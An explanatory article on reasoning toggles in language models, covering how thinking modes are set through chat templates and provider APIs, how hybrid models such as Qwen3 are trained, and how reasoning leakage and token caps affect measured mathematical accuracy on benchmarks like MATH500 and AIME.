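# Reasoning toggles in language models and their effect on mathematical accuracy

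## What a reasoning toggle changes

A reasoning toggle is a setting that turns a language model's extended reasoning on or off. When it is on, the model writes out its working before it answers, sometimes in thousands of words, in a marked part of the output called the thinking block. When it is off, the model skips that block. The model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, are the same either way. A model trained to work both ways is called a hybrid model, with a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode. Mathematics is convenient for measuring the difference because a competition problem usually has one right answer, and reaching it takes several steps that build on each other.

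The strongest closed models of late 2026 no longer let users turn reasoning off, so direct on/off comparisons come mostly from older models and from open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to turn thinking off. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject the equivalent setting. The switch is still common among open models. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), a benchmark for models that take images and video as well as text, covers 21 open models, 13 of which have an official thinking mode.

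### One token at a time

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) write this as a recursion in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. If the prompt is x₁, …, xₙ and TF stands for one run of the model, the first new token is TF(x₁, …, xₙ). After i new tokens, the next one is TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁, …, xₙ₊ᵢ), so the model takes both the prompt and everything it has already written as input.

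Each run does only a fixed amount of work in sequence, because the transformer (the network design behind these models) passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Take the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. Euclid's method divides the larger number by the smaller, keeps the remainder, and repeats until nothing is left over:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

The answer is 21. Each division after the first needs the remainder from the one before. A model that must print the answer at once has to do all three divisions within its layers or find a shortcut. If the model instead writes down the first line, 147 is in its text and later runs can read it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) describes each intermediate token as a kind of recurrent state, which stores a result for later use.

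Li and colleagues proved that without intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits can handle. With T intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, however, the transformer is still limited to AC⁰. The team also trained transformers on four tasks. Modular addition, which parallel computation handles well, needed little depth. The other three tasks, composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits, probably require serial computation. On these, models without written steps needed great depth or failed altogether, while models with written steps succeeded once their depth passed a small threshold.

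These theorems concern what happens as inputs grow, so a large model could still get the divisor of two particular numbers in one go. They also describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, not what it will learn in training.

### From a prompt to a switch

The practical history of reasoning toggles starts with prompting. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few solved examples, with the steps written out, before each question. In one test question, a cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more, and the model had to work out how many it had. The model answered 27 after examples that showed only answers, but after examples that included the steps it wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT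 and PaLM models. It helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and on one-step problems it added very little or did harm.

"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" includes two control experiments that bear on why writing out reasoning improves accuracy. In one, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, which gave it extra tokens but no written reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Accuracy in both was about the same as when the model answered directly. In those models, at least, accuracy did not improve with extra tokens alone or with reasoning that came too late to affect the answer.

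The next step was to train models to reason at length. In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI trained o1 this way. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that o1 scored 74.4% on AIME 2024, a competition exam, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. Because o1 and GPT-4o are different models, the gap reflects more than the effect of reasoning before answering.

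The Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method a few months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the training run sampled 16 responses from DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It rewarded correct final answers and reasoning placed between the right tags, then shifted the model toward responses that scored above the average for that question. The reward did not specify how to reason. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, responses grew longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches.

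Before Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, a developer who wanted both quick replies and long reasoning typically had to keep two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet offered both modes in one, and Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025) billed it as "the first hybrid reasoning model on the market". According to Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), the toggle gives the same model more time rather than switching to a second one. Three months later, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) introduced a family of open-weight models, from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, with both modes in each model. Outside researchers could now switch modes on their own machines and hold everything else fixed.

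### What "off" can mean

"Reasoning off" blurs together conditions that a mathematical comparison needs to keep apart. The divisor problem shows them:

| Condition | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 21 |
| Working in the visible answer | 1071 = 2 × 462 + 147; 462 = 3 × 147 + 21; 147 = 7 × 21 + 0. The greatest common divisor is 21. |
| Separate thinking block | In the block: the three divisions. In the answer: The greatest common divisor is 21. |

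Under the token-by-token account, visible working and a thinking block do the same basic job, because both put the intermediate results in the text before the answer. They differ in where the text appears and in how training has shaped it. Reasoning in a thinking block tends to be exploratory. Anthropic describes Claude restating the question, trying approaches, checking results and dropping paths that fail. A response can also contain both. In Anthropic's example with 1071 and 462, the thinking block contains the three divisions and the visible answer explains the method again.

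Turning the toggle off removes the thinking block, but the model may still write out its reasoning in the reply. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) measured output length in both modes. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-9B still averaged about 1,700 tokens per problem on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and 12,800 on AIME 2025, where every answer is a whole number of at most three digits. With thinking on, the averages were 9,100 and 23,100. Seed-OSS-36B, by contrast, averaged only 915 tokens with thinking off across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and code. Visible working with thinking off is known as leakage. It narrows the measured gap between the modes because a model like Qwen3.5-9B still does a lot of reasoning with the toggle off.

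A toggle alone is not enough to get a strictly immediate answer. *S1Arena-MM* gets one by reading the probabilities of the possible answer labels straight after the prompt, so the model generates no tokens. This works when the answer comes from a short list of options, but much less well when it is a formula.

### Controls and caps

Most models that offer some control over reasoning use one or more of these:

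- A binary switch turns thinking on or off, as in Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.
- An effort level is a named setting, such as low, medium or high in gpt-oss-20B, that guides how much the model reasons without fixing a token count.
- A thinking budget is a number of tokens that serves as the target or limit for reasoning, as in Seed-OSS-36B.
- Adaptive thinking lets the model decide on each request whether and how much to reason, as in Claude Opus 5.5.

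The boundaries are loose in practice. OpenAI notes that its models also adapt within an effort level, spending fewer tokens on simple tasks.

Unlike a thinking budget, a token cap is a hard limit on the length of the whole output, including thinking tokens. A response that reaches the cap stops there, which can happen before the model has written any visible answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens when they start experimenting.

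A tight token cap can make a model score lower with thinking on than with thinking off. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with a cap of 256 tokens in both modes. The model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with thinking on. Of the thinking responses, 98.6% hit the cap, and the few that finished were all correct, so the low score reflects truncation far more than bad reasoning. Thinking mode matched non-thinking mode only at a cap of 2,048 tokens.

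Removing the limit altogether can leave a model reasoning indefinitely. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening on a noticeable share of prompts with thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B, which never closed the thinking block. Its evaluators set a thinking budget of 32K tokens, after which the software forces the model out of the block. Unlike a cap, this leaves the model room to answer.

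### The problems and the score

Researchers measure mathematical accuracy on fixed sets of problems. One such set, MATH500, is a subset of MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes MATH as spanning seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. To get more training data, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) moved 4,500 of MATH's test problems into the training set and kept 500, chosen uniformly at random, which became MATH500.

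The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a difficult three-hour contest with 15 questions. The Mathematical Association of America invites at least the top 2.5% of scorers on one qualifying contest and the top 5% on another. There are two versions each year, so "AIME 2025" in a research paper often means 30 problems. Every answer is an integer from 0 to 999, so grading only requires comparing two numbers, and a blind guess is almost never right.

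*AMO-Bench* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2025) introduced 50 new problems because the leading models were scoring near the maximum on older sets. Experts checked that each problem was at least as hard as the International Mathematical Olympiad. At least two advanced reasoning models also had to get each problem wrong at least once in three tries. That filter lowers the scores of models similar to those used for filtering. Software grades the 39 problems whose answers are numbers, sets or formulas. The other 11 need a descriptive answer, such as one minimum for n = 3 and a different one for larger n, so a second language model grades each answer five times and the majority verdict counts.

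The scores in the last column are for GPT-5 at high effort, from the updated paper by Liu, An and colleagues (2026), in *AMO-Bench*.

| Test set | Problems | Answer format | GPT-5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | Number or expression | 99.2% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | Integer from 0 to 999 | 94.6% |
| AMO-Bench | 50 | Number, set, formula or description | 52.4% |

A model that already scores 99% has almost no room to improve, so the easier sets are informative mainly for smaller or older models. AIME now has the same limitation. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 in thinking mode had scored 100% on that year's exam (Doroshenko, 2026, in *AI Benchmark Digest*). The best result in the updated AMO-Bench paper is 63.1%, by Gemini 3 Pro, but all 36 models it covers date from 2025 or earlier, so that figure doesn't show how well current models can do. The problems in the older sets are also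 public, and models may have seen them in training. DeepSeek filtered its training data for matching passages, but *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this kind of filter misses paraphrases.

The usual score is pass@1, the probability that a single response is correct, averaged over the problems. Because models normally choose tokens partly at random, one attempt per problem gives a noisy estimate, so evaluators sample k responses and average:

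pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

Here pᵢ is 1 if the i-th response is correct and 0 if it isn't, and the test score is the mean of this value over all problems. DeepSeek used k = 64 for AIME and 16 for MATH, with a token cap of 32,768. The AMO-Bench papers use k = 32 and report the result as AVG@32. More samples reduce the random variation on each problem, but on a 30-problem exam each problem is still worth 3.3 percentage points. Some papers also report a majority-vote score, which grades only the most common answer among many samples and is usually higher. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 83.3% with a majority vote over 64 samples, compared with a pass@1 of 74.4%.

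## How the switch is set in templates and APIs

A language model only continues the text it receives, so a reasoning toggle normally has to reach it as text. Anyone can print that text for an open-weight model and see what the toggle changed. With a closed model, the developer sets a field in a request to the provider's API (the interface through which programs use the model), and the provider's servers build the prompt where the developer can't see it. The mechanism can still be similar, as Anthropic states that Claude's thinking configuration and effort level both become part of the prompt.

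### The empty thinking block

A chat program stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with who wrote it. A chat template is a short piece of code that turns the list into a single text, with markers where each turn begins and ends. Alibaba's Qwen team publishes a template with each model's weights. In Qwen3, the toggle is a template parameter called enable_thinking, which is true by default.

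Suppose the user asks for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The template produces the following prompt, with its markers described in words:

| Part of the text | enable_thinking=True | enable_thinking=False |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn | A start marker, the word "user", the question, an end marker | The same |
| Start of the reply | A start marker, the word "assistant" | The same |
| Added by the template | Nothing | An opening think tag, an empty line, a closing think tag, an empty line |
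| What the model normally writes next | An opening think tag, then its reasoning | The visible answer |

Turning thinking off in Qwen-3 only adds an empty, closed thinking block to the prompt and leaves the network unchanged. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) includes the few lines of code that insert the block. In the model's training data, an answer comes after a closed block, so the model continues as if it had finished reasoning.

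A template can also force a model to think. The template for QwQ, an earlier Qwen reasoning model, ends with an opening think tag and no closing one, so the model starts inside the thinking block. The template for Qwen3-Thinking-2507, a later version that works only in thinking mode, does the same. Its output contains a closing tag without an opening one, because the opening tag was in the prompt. In Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode, the empty thinking block is also in the prompt, which is why Qwen says in the model card that the response contains no thinking block.

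These details affect automatic grading. Qwen's sample code treats everything before the last closing tag as reasoning and everything after it as the answer. If there is no closing tag, it treats the whole output as the answer. If a response hit the token cap in the middle of its reasoning, the grader would therefore receive the unfinished reasoning as the answer, and a grader that picks out the last number could score an intermediate result.

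In its guide to the Qwen3 series, Qwen writes that enable_thinking=False will "strictly prevent" thinking content. That is a little too strong, because the template controls how the reply starts but not what comes next, so leakage is still possible. In *Fixed jinja chat templates for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 & 3.8 (v22.1)*, a set of modified templates from outside the company, eemin reports that Qwen models often write stray reasoning tags when thinking is off.

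### Typed commands

Qwen3 users can also type /think or /no_think in a message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Qwen calls these commands a soft switch and the template parameter a hard switch. If a conversation contains several commands, the model follows the latest one.

After /no_think, the template adds nothing to the reply, so the model has to recognise the command and write the empty thinking block itself. With enable_thinking=False, the template writes the empty block, and typing /think has no effect.

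The hard switch gives a cleaner accuracy comparison because the user's message stays identical in both modes and the result doesn't depend on how reliably the model follows a typed command. Google's open-weight Gemma 4 models use a special token in the system prompt, so the signal comes before the question rather than at the start of the reply.

### Budgets and effort levels in open models

Software can also interrupt the reasoning partway. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a thinking budget that works like this:

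1. The developer sets a number of thinking tokens.
2. The software counts tokens as the model reasons.
3. At the limit, the software halts the model and inserts a sentence to the effect that time is short and the solution must come from the thinking so far, followed by the closing tag.
4. The model continues from there and writes its answer.

The Qwen team did not train the model for such interruptions. It found that the ability appeared once the model had learned both modes.

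Effort levels can be set without counting tokens. In August 2026, Qwen released the open weights of Qwen3.8, and developers set its reasoning depth with the `reasoning_effort` parameter. According to eemin, the template implements this setting by adding an instruction to the prompt. At `low`, the instruction is to keep thinking brief and focused, and at `xhigh`, it is to validate key assumptions and consider plausible alternatives. The official default was `xhigh`, and eemin reports that on complex tasks this could lead the model to keep exploring alternatives until it reached the token cap without giving an answer.

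### Anthropic: from a budget to adaptive thinking

A request to Claude has two relevant settings. The thinking field controls whether Claude reasons in thinking blocks, and effort guides how much work goes into the whole response, thinking included. The values that the thinking field accepts have changed from one model to the next, as the Opus line shows:

| Model | Token budget | Adaptive thinking | Off setting | If the request omits the field |
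|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | No | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes, but deprecated | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | No | Yes | Yes | Off |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | Yes | At high effort or below | Adaptive |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | No | Adaptive |

As the last column shows, a script that omits the thinking field runs Opus 4.8 with thinking off and Opus 5 with thinking on. An evaluator who changes only the model's name may therefore change the mode without noticing.

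According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a simple factual question may get no thinking block under adaptive thinking, while a multistep mathematics problem triggers deeper reasoning. The effort setting, which has five levels, changes how readily Claude thinks. At low, Claude skips thinking on simple tasks; at high, it thinks on most requests that would benefit; and at max, it can reason at any length. No level guarantees a thinking block on every request.

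Under this arrangement, a "thinking on" score can therefore include responses with no thinking. These are probably rare on olympiad problems and more common on school-level ones, where they would shrink the measured gap between the modes. Evaluators can check for this by counting the responses that contain a thinking block. They should also start a new conversation for each problem, because Anthropic notes that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows.

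Anthropic's smaller current models can still skip reasoning. Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts the value "disabled" at high effort or below. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects "disabled" but accepts "between_tools" at the same effort levels. This setting turns off thinking before the answer and keeps only short progress notes between calls to outside tools such as a code editor. If the request involves no tools, the response contains only text, so "between_tools" works as an off switch on an ordinary mathematics problem.

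Anthropic warns that, with thinking switched off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally leaves internal tags in its visible output or writes a tool call as plain text. In a mathematics test, either could cause errors when software extracts the final answer.

### OpenAI: one scale from none to max

In OpenAI's API, the `reasoning.effort` parameter both turns reasoning off and sets its level. Its possible values are `none`, `minimal`, `low`, `medium`, `high`, `xhigh` and `max`, though each model supports only some of them. OpenAI suggests `none` for tasks where delay matters most and reasoning brings no benefit, such as voice applications and classification. GPT-5.5 accepts `none`, but GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models reject it, and GPT-6.1 Sol rejects both `none` and `minimal`.

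GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models also have a reasoning.mode setting, which can be standard or pro. In pro mode, the model does more work for each answer, and OpenAI bills for all of it at the model's usual rate per token. The mode is independent of the effort level, so a model can run at medium effort in either mode. A published score that gives only the effort level therefore omits a setting that could affect accuracy and cost.

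On supported GPT-6 and later models, developers can change the effort level partway through a conversation. But the response record still shows the level in the original request, so researchers who rely on it alone could mislabel their results.

### Google: from a budget to levels

Google introduced a parameter called thinkingBudget with its Gemini 2.5 models. Its value is a number of tokens, where 0 turns thinking off and −1 lets the model adjust the amount to the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepts any budget up to 24,576 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro goes up to 32,768, but its minimum is 128, so thinking can't be turned off.

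Google's documentation is inconsistent about the default for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The developer guide lists thinking as off by default, while the Google Cloud documentation lists an automatic default of up to 8,192 thinking tokens. Evaluators should set the budget explicitly to know which mode produced a score.

With Gemini 3, Google moved to thinkingLevel, which has up to four values: minimal, low, medium and high. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* describes these levels as relative guidelines rather than strict token guarantees. For most queries, minimal behaves as if thinking were off, but Google warns that it doesn't guarantee this and that the model may still reason very briefly on complex tasks. This could happen with hard mathematics.

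Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't support even this near-off setting, and Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash return an error for it. The lowest level on all three is `low`.

### What each setting guarantees

Only some of these controls set a firm limit. The table compares them from the point of view of someone running a test.

| Setting | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| max_tokens (Anthropic), max_output_tokens (OpenAI) | The greatest possible length of the output, thinking included | Whether the model reaches an answer before the limit |
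| Effort (Anthropic, OpenAI), thinkingLevel (Google) | A general tendency to reason less or more | The number of thinking tokens on any one problem |
| thinkingBudget above 0 (Google) | A target for the number of thinking tokens | How far the model goes over or under it |
| thinkingLevel set to minimal (Google) | Very little thinking | Whether thinking is fully off |
| thinkingBudget set to 0 (Google) | No thinking content in the response | Reasoning in the visible answer |

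The last row covers leakage in Google's models. Google Cloud tells developers that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite might still output reasoning-style text when the budget is 0.

When a response stops at a hard limit, Anthropic's API gives the stop reason "max_tokens" and OpenAI's gives the status "incomplete". Researchers can use these labels to separate wrong answers from responses that were cut off before giving an answer. Anthropic offers two remedies for truncation, raising the limit or lowering the effort level. In an experiment, however, lowering the effort also changes the amount of reasoning being measured.

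### Which models still have an off setting

Among closed models, the off setting is disappearing from the top of each range first.

| Models | Can users turn thinking off? |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Before the answer, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | Yes, at high effort or below |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes |
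| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | No |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | No |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash | Not with certainty, since the lowest level is minimal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Yes |
| Qwen3 (original release), Qwen3.5 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B (open weights) | No |
| Qwen3.8-Max (hosted by Alibaba) | Yes |

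The providers' guides don't explain these restrictions. One plausible reason is that adaptive thinking makes a manual switch less useful. If a model already skips its reasoning on easy requests, most customers lose little when the switch is removed. Researchers lose more, because they want to turn reasoning off on problems where the model would choose to use it. A common workaround is to ask for a direct answer in the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* reports that this usually kept Fable 5.1 from thinking, but in the company's tests it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above.

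Some open-weight models have no reasoning switch. In July 2025, Qwen replaced the two modes of its largest Qwen3 model with separate Instruct and Thinking versions. Their weights differ, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. Qwen3.5 later combined both modes in one model again. Qwen's platform documentation now lists hybrid models separately from thinking-only ones.

Unusually, Qwen3.8 gives users more control over reasoning in the hosted version than in the downloadable one. In the model card for the open flagship, Qwen lists non-thinking mode as one of the extra features of the hosted Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article on a DeepLearning.AI site, gives the hosted model's reasoning settings as none, low, medium and xhigh. *Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B*, a page from Vercel, which resells access to models, describes thinking in the open version as always on.

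Sources conflict on whether thinking can be disabled in the smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Together AI, which hosts the model, says developers can disable it for individual requests. eemin reports that the official Qwen3.8 template stops with an error when enable_thinking is false, but doesn't distinguish between the two model sizes. The sizes may have different templates, or Together AI may use its own template.

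Anyone who downloads the weights can edit the template, and eemin's version restores the off setting. That makes an on/off test possible on the open flagship, but Qwen doesn't offer the off setting for those weights. A low score with reasoning off could therefore reflect an unfamiliar prompt as much as the lack of reasoning.

### Hidden reasoning and its cost

With open weights, the user can read everything in the thinking block. The three large closed providers don't show it in full:

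- Anthropic returns a summary written by a different model, or, by default on its newer models, an empty thinking block. The full reasoning travels with the response in encrypted form, so that a program can send it back in later turns.
- OpenAI keeps the raw reasoning hidden and provides a summary if the developer asks for one.
- Google also offers summaries on request.

The three divisions in Anthropic's example with 1071 and 462 are thus part of a summary, and the full reasoning may have been longer.

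Anthropic says summaries of a model's reasoning keep the benefits of thinking while preventing misuse. OpenAI drops hidden reasoning from a conversation when the developer switches to another model family, and describes this as one of its safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. On several recent Anthropic models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, a request to reproduce the internal reasoning in the visible answer may be refused.

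For mathematics research, the hidden text means that nobody outside the company can find the line where a closed model's solution went wrong, or count thinking tokens by reading the response. The count has to come from the usage record, a short block of numbers that the API returns with each answer. Anthropic gives this example:

| Field | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 25 |
| Output tokens | 348 |
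| Thinking tokens, included in the output tokens | 312 |

Thinking uses 312 of the 348 output tokens, or roughly 90%, which leaves about 36 for the visible answer. Anthropic charges for all 348, whether it returns a summary of the thinking or an empty block.

Prices in the Anthropic migration guide turn these counts into money. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens:

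Input: 25 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $0.00020
Thinking: 312 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.01248
Visible answer: 36 × $40 / 1,000,000 = $0.00144
Total: $0.01412

Both per-token prices are half as high for Claude Opus 5.5, which would bring the total to $0.00706. Without the thinking tokens, the Fable 5.2 request would cost $0.00164, about an eighth as much as with them. On a model that has an off switch, using it would often save less than this, because leaked reasoning costs the same per token.

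Hard problems cost much more. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 23,100 tokens per response on AIME 2025, and a response of that length would cost 92 cents at Fable 5.2's price, though Claude's output lengths would differ. Sampling 64 such responses for each of the 30 problems would cost about $1,770.

Providers report token counts differently, so subtracting thinking tokens from the output count doesn't always give the length of the visible answer. OpenAI and Anthropic include thinking tokens in the output total and list them again in a breakdown. Google reports thinking tokens and visible output tokens in separate fields and bills for the sum. In one example from Google Cloud's documentation, the request is to solve x² + 4x + 4 = 0, and the record shows 886 thinking tokens out of a total of 1,525. The remaining 639 tokens include both the prompt and the visible answer, which solves the equation by several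 methods even though the model had already solved it in the thinking block.

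## How one model is trained to have two modes

An empty thinking block works as an off switch only if training has taught the model to answer directly after one. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes how Qwen taught this to its largest models in four stages of post-training, the phase that turns a network that only continues text into an assistant. The switch greatly changes the model's behaviour, but some reasoning still ends up in the visible answer. Several research groups have since investigated why, using open-weight models, most of them small. The strongest closed models may behave differently.

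### Qwen3's four stages

Training starts with what Qwen calls a long chain-of-thought cold start, a short round of supervised fine-tuning in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Qwen collected problems in mathematics, code, logic and science that had checkable answers, and dropped any that an older model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, could solve without step-by-step reasoning. Qwen's reasoning model QwQ-32B then wrote several solutions to each remaining problem. Qwen threw out solutions with wrong answers, heavy repetition, obvious guessing, or a summary that didn't match the reasoning. It deliberately kept this stage small so that the model would learn to reason without settling too early on one way of doing it.

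The next stage is reinforcement learning for reasoning, which uses the same method that DeepSeek used for R1. The Qwen team chose 3,995 problems that the model hadn't seen in the cold start and were as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 training steps, the AIME 2024 score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

The third stage, thinking mode fusion, adds the non-thinking mode. It is another round of supervised fine-tuning, this time on a mixture of two kinds of examples. For the thinking examples, the model from the previous stage solves the cold-start problems again, and Qwen keeps the acceptable solutions. Training the model on its own output helps protect the reasoning ability it already has. The non-thinking examples cover a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, translation, creative writing and role-play. The two kinds have the same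 layout:

| Part of the example | Thinking | Non-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| User's turn | The question, then /think | The question, then /no_think |
| Thinking block | The reasoning | Empty |
| Visible answer | The response | The response |

Some thinking examples leave out the /think command, so the model thinks by default. Some longer conversations contain several commands in random places, which teaches the model to follow the latest one.

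In mathematics, a non-thinking training example can still include solution steps. Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026), in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, built training data in Qwen3's format from GSM8K. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. The non-thinking example for this problem has an empty thinking block, followed by the steps 48/2 = 24 and 48 + 24 = 72, and then the final answer. A model trained on such examples learns to write a short solution with thinking off, so a little leakage of reasoning into non-thinking mode is intended.

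The last stage, general reinforcement learning, covers more than 20 kinds of task. Among other things, it rewards obeying /think and /no_think and putting the tags in the right places. Qwen tested mode switching with conversations that contained randomly placed commands, and Qwen3-32B's score rose from 88.7% after fusion to 98.9% after general reinforcement learning. However, a model that switches correctly can still write a lot of reasoning in its answer.

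Qwen3-32B became slightly less accurate at hard mathematics after the second mode was added. Its AIME 2024 score in thinking mode fell from 83.8% before fusion to 81.9% after it, and to 81.4% after the last stage. The total drop of 2.4 points is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam, but the model's score on a coding benchmark fell by a similar amount. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills. The team accepted the loss because other abilities improved. On one test of following instructions, the thinking-mode score rose from 73.0% to 85.0%.

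Qwen3-8B and the other small models in the family learned from the larger ones by distillation instead of going through these four stages. A small model first imitated responses that its larger teachers had written in both modes. It then wrote its own responses in either mode, and training moved its token probabilities closer to the teacher's. The Qwen team compared this second step with reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, starting from the same 8B model. Distillation brought the AIME 2024 score to 74.4% using 1,800 GPU hours, while reinforcement learning reached 67.6% using 17,920. But a small model that copies its teacher's non-thinking responses may also copy any leakage in them.

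### Reasoning with the switch off

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well the switch works in Qwen3-8B. It compared the model with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model with no thinking mode.

| Test set | Qwen3-8B, thinking on | Qwen3-8B, thinking off | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.8%, 4,384 tokens | 82.9%, 958 tokens | 59.9%, 703 tokens |
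| AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 11,395 tokens | 24.0%, 4,062 tokens | 6.7%, 1,729 tokens |

Turning thinking off cut the length of the AIME responses by almost two thirds, but they were still more than twice as long as those of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", which tend to appear when a model reconsiders its work. Qwen3-8B's AIME responses contained 12,184 of these words with thinking on and 184 with thinking off, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's contained none.

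One AIME problem describes a triangle with sides 5, 9 and 10 inside a circle and asks for the length of a chord as a fraction m/n, with m + n as the answer. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B left the thinking block empty and worked through the problem in its visible answer. Partway through, it wrote "Wait — this is not correct", and it ended with the wrong answer, 51. With thinking on, it found the length 100/13 and gave the correct answer, 113.

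To check whether such cases were typical, the team used another model, gpt-oss-20B, to sort responses into three groups: no reasoning, reasoning in the visible answer, and reasoning in the thinking block. They tested Qwen3-4B, 8B and 14B on MATH500, AIME 2024 and a set of science questions. With thinking off, gpt-oss-20B classified 92–100% of responses as reasoning in the visible answer, depending on the model and test set, which suggests that immediate answers are rare. But that group includes any step-by-step work, so Natalia's two lines of arithmetic would probably count the same as several pages of trial and error, and token counts are a better measure of how much reasoning leaks.

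The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct can't show how much the leaked reasoning helps, because the two models differ in much more than the thinking mode. Qwen3's pretraining used about twice as many tokens, and Qwen3-8B learned from much larger teachers, so it might score higher with thinking off because it knows more mathematics. The baseline score is also inconsistent. Wang and colleagues give Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 59.9% on MATH500 in one table and 75.4% in another. Using the higher figure reduces its gap to Qwen3-8B's non-thinking mode from 23 points to less than 8.

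### A matched comparison

A fairer test needs models that differ only in whether their training included thinking examples. Wang and colleagues made three versions of the same Qwen2.5-7B model. Each learned from 80,000 examples drawn from OpenR1-Math, a collection of mathematics problems with both short solutions and long reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. One version saw only thinking examples, one saw only short answers, and the hybrid saw both in a ratio of about five to four. All other training settings were the same. These are the results on MATH500:

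| Training examples | Mode tested | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | Thinking | 86.7% | 4,341 |
| Both kinds | Thinking | 86.1% | 4,539 |
| Both kinds | Non-thinking | 77.4% | 2,971 |
| Short answers only | Non-thinking | 53.1% | 430 |

In thinking mode, the hybrid did almost as well as the version trained only to think. With thinking off, it scored 24 points higher than the short-answer version and wrote about seven times as much. Its non-thinking responses contained 64,622 "wait"-type words, while the short-answer version produced none. Because all three versions had the same starting weights, number of examples and source of problems, the difference has to come from the contents of the training mixture.

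On MATH500, turning thinking on appears to add 8.7 points for the hybrid, but the gap between the thinking-only and short-answer versions is 33.6 points. Someone who tested only the hybrid could conclude that extended reasoning contributes little, when much of the reasoning had moved into the visible answer.

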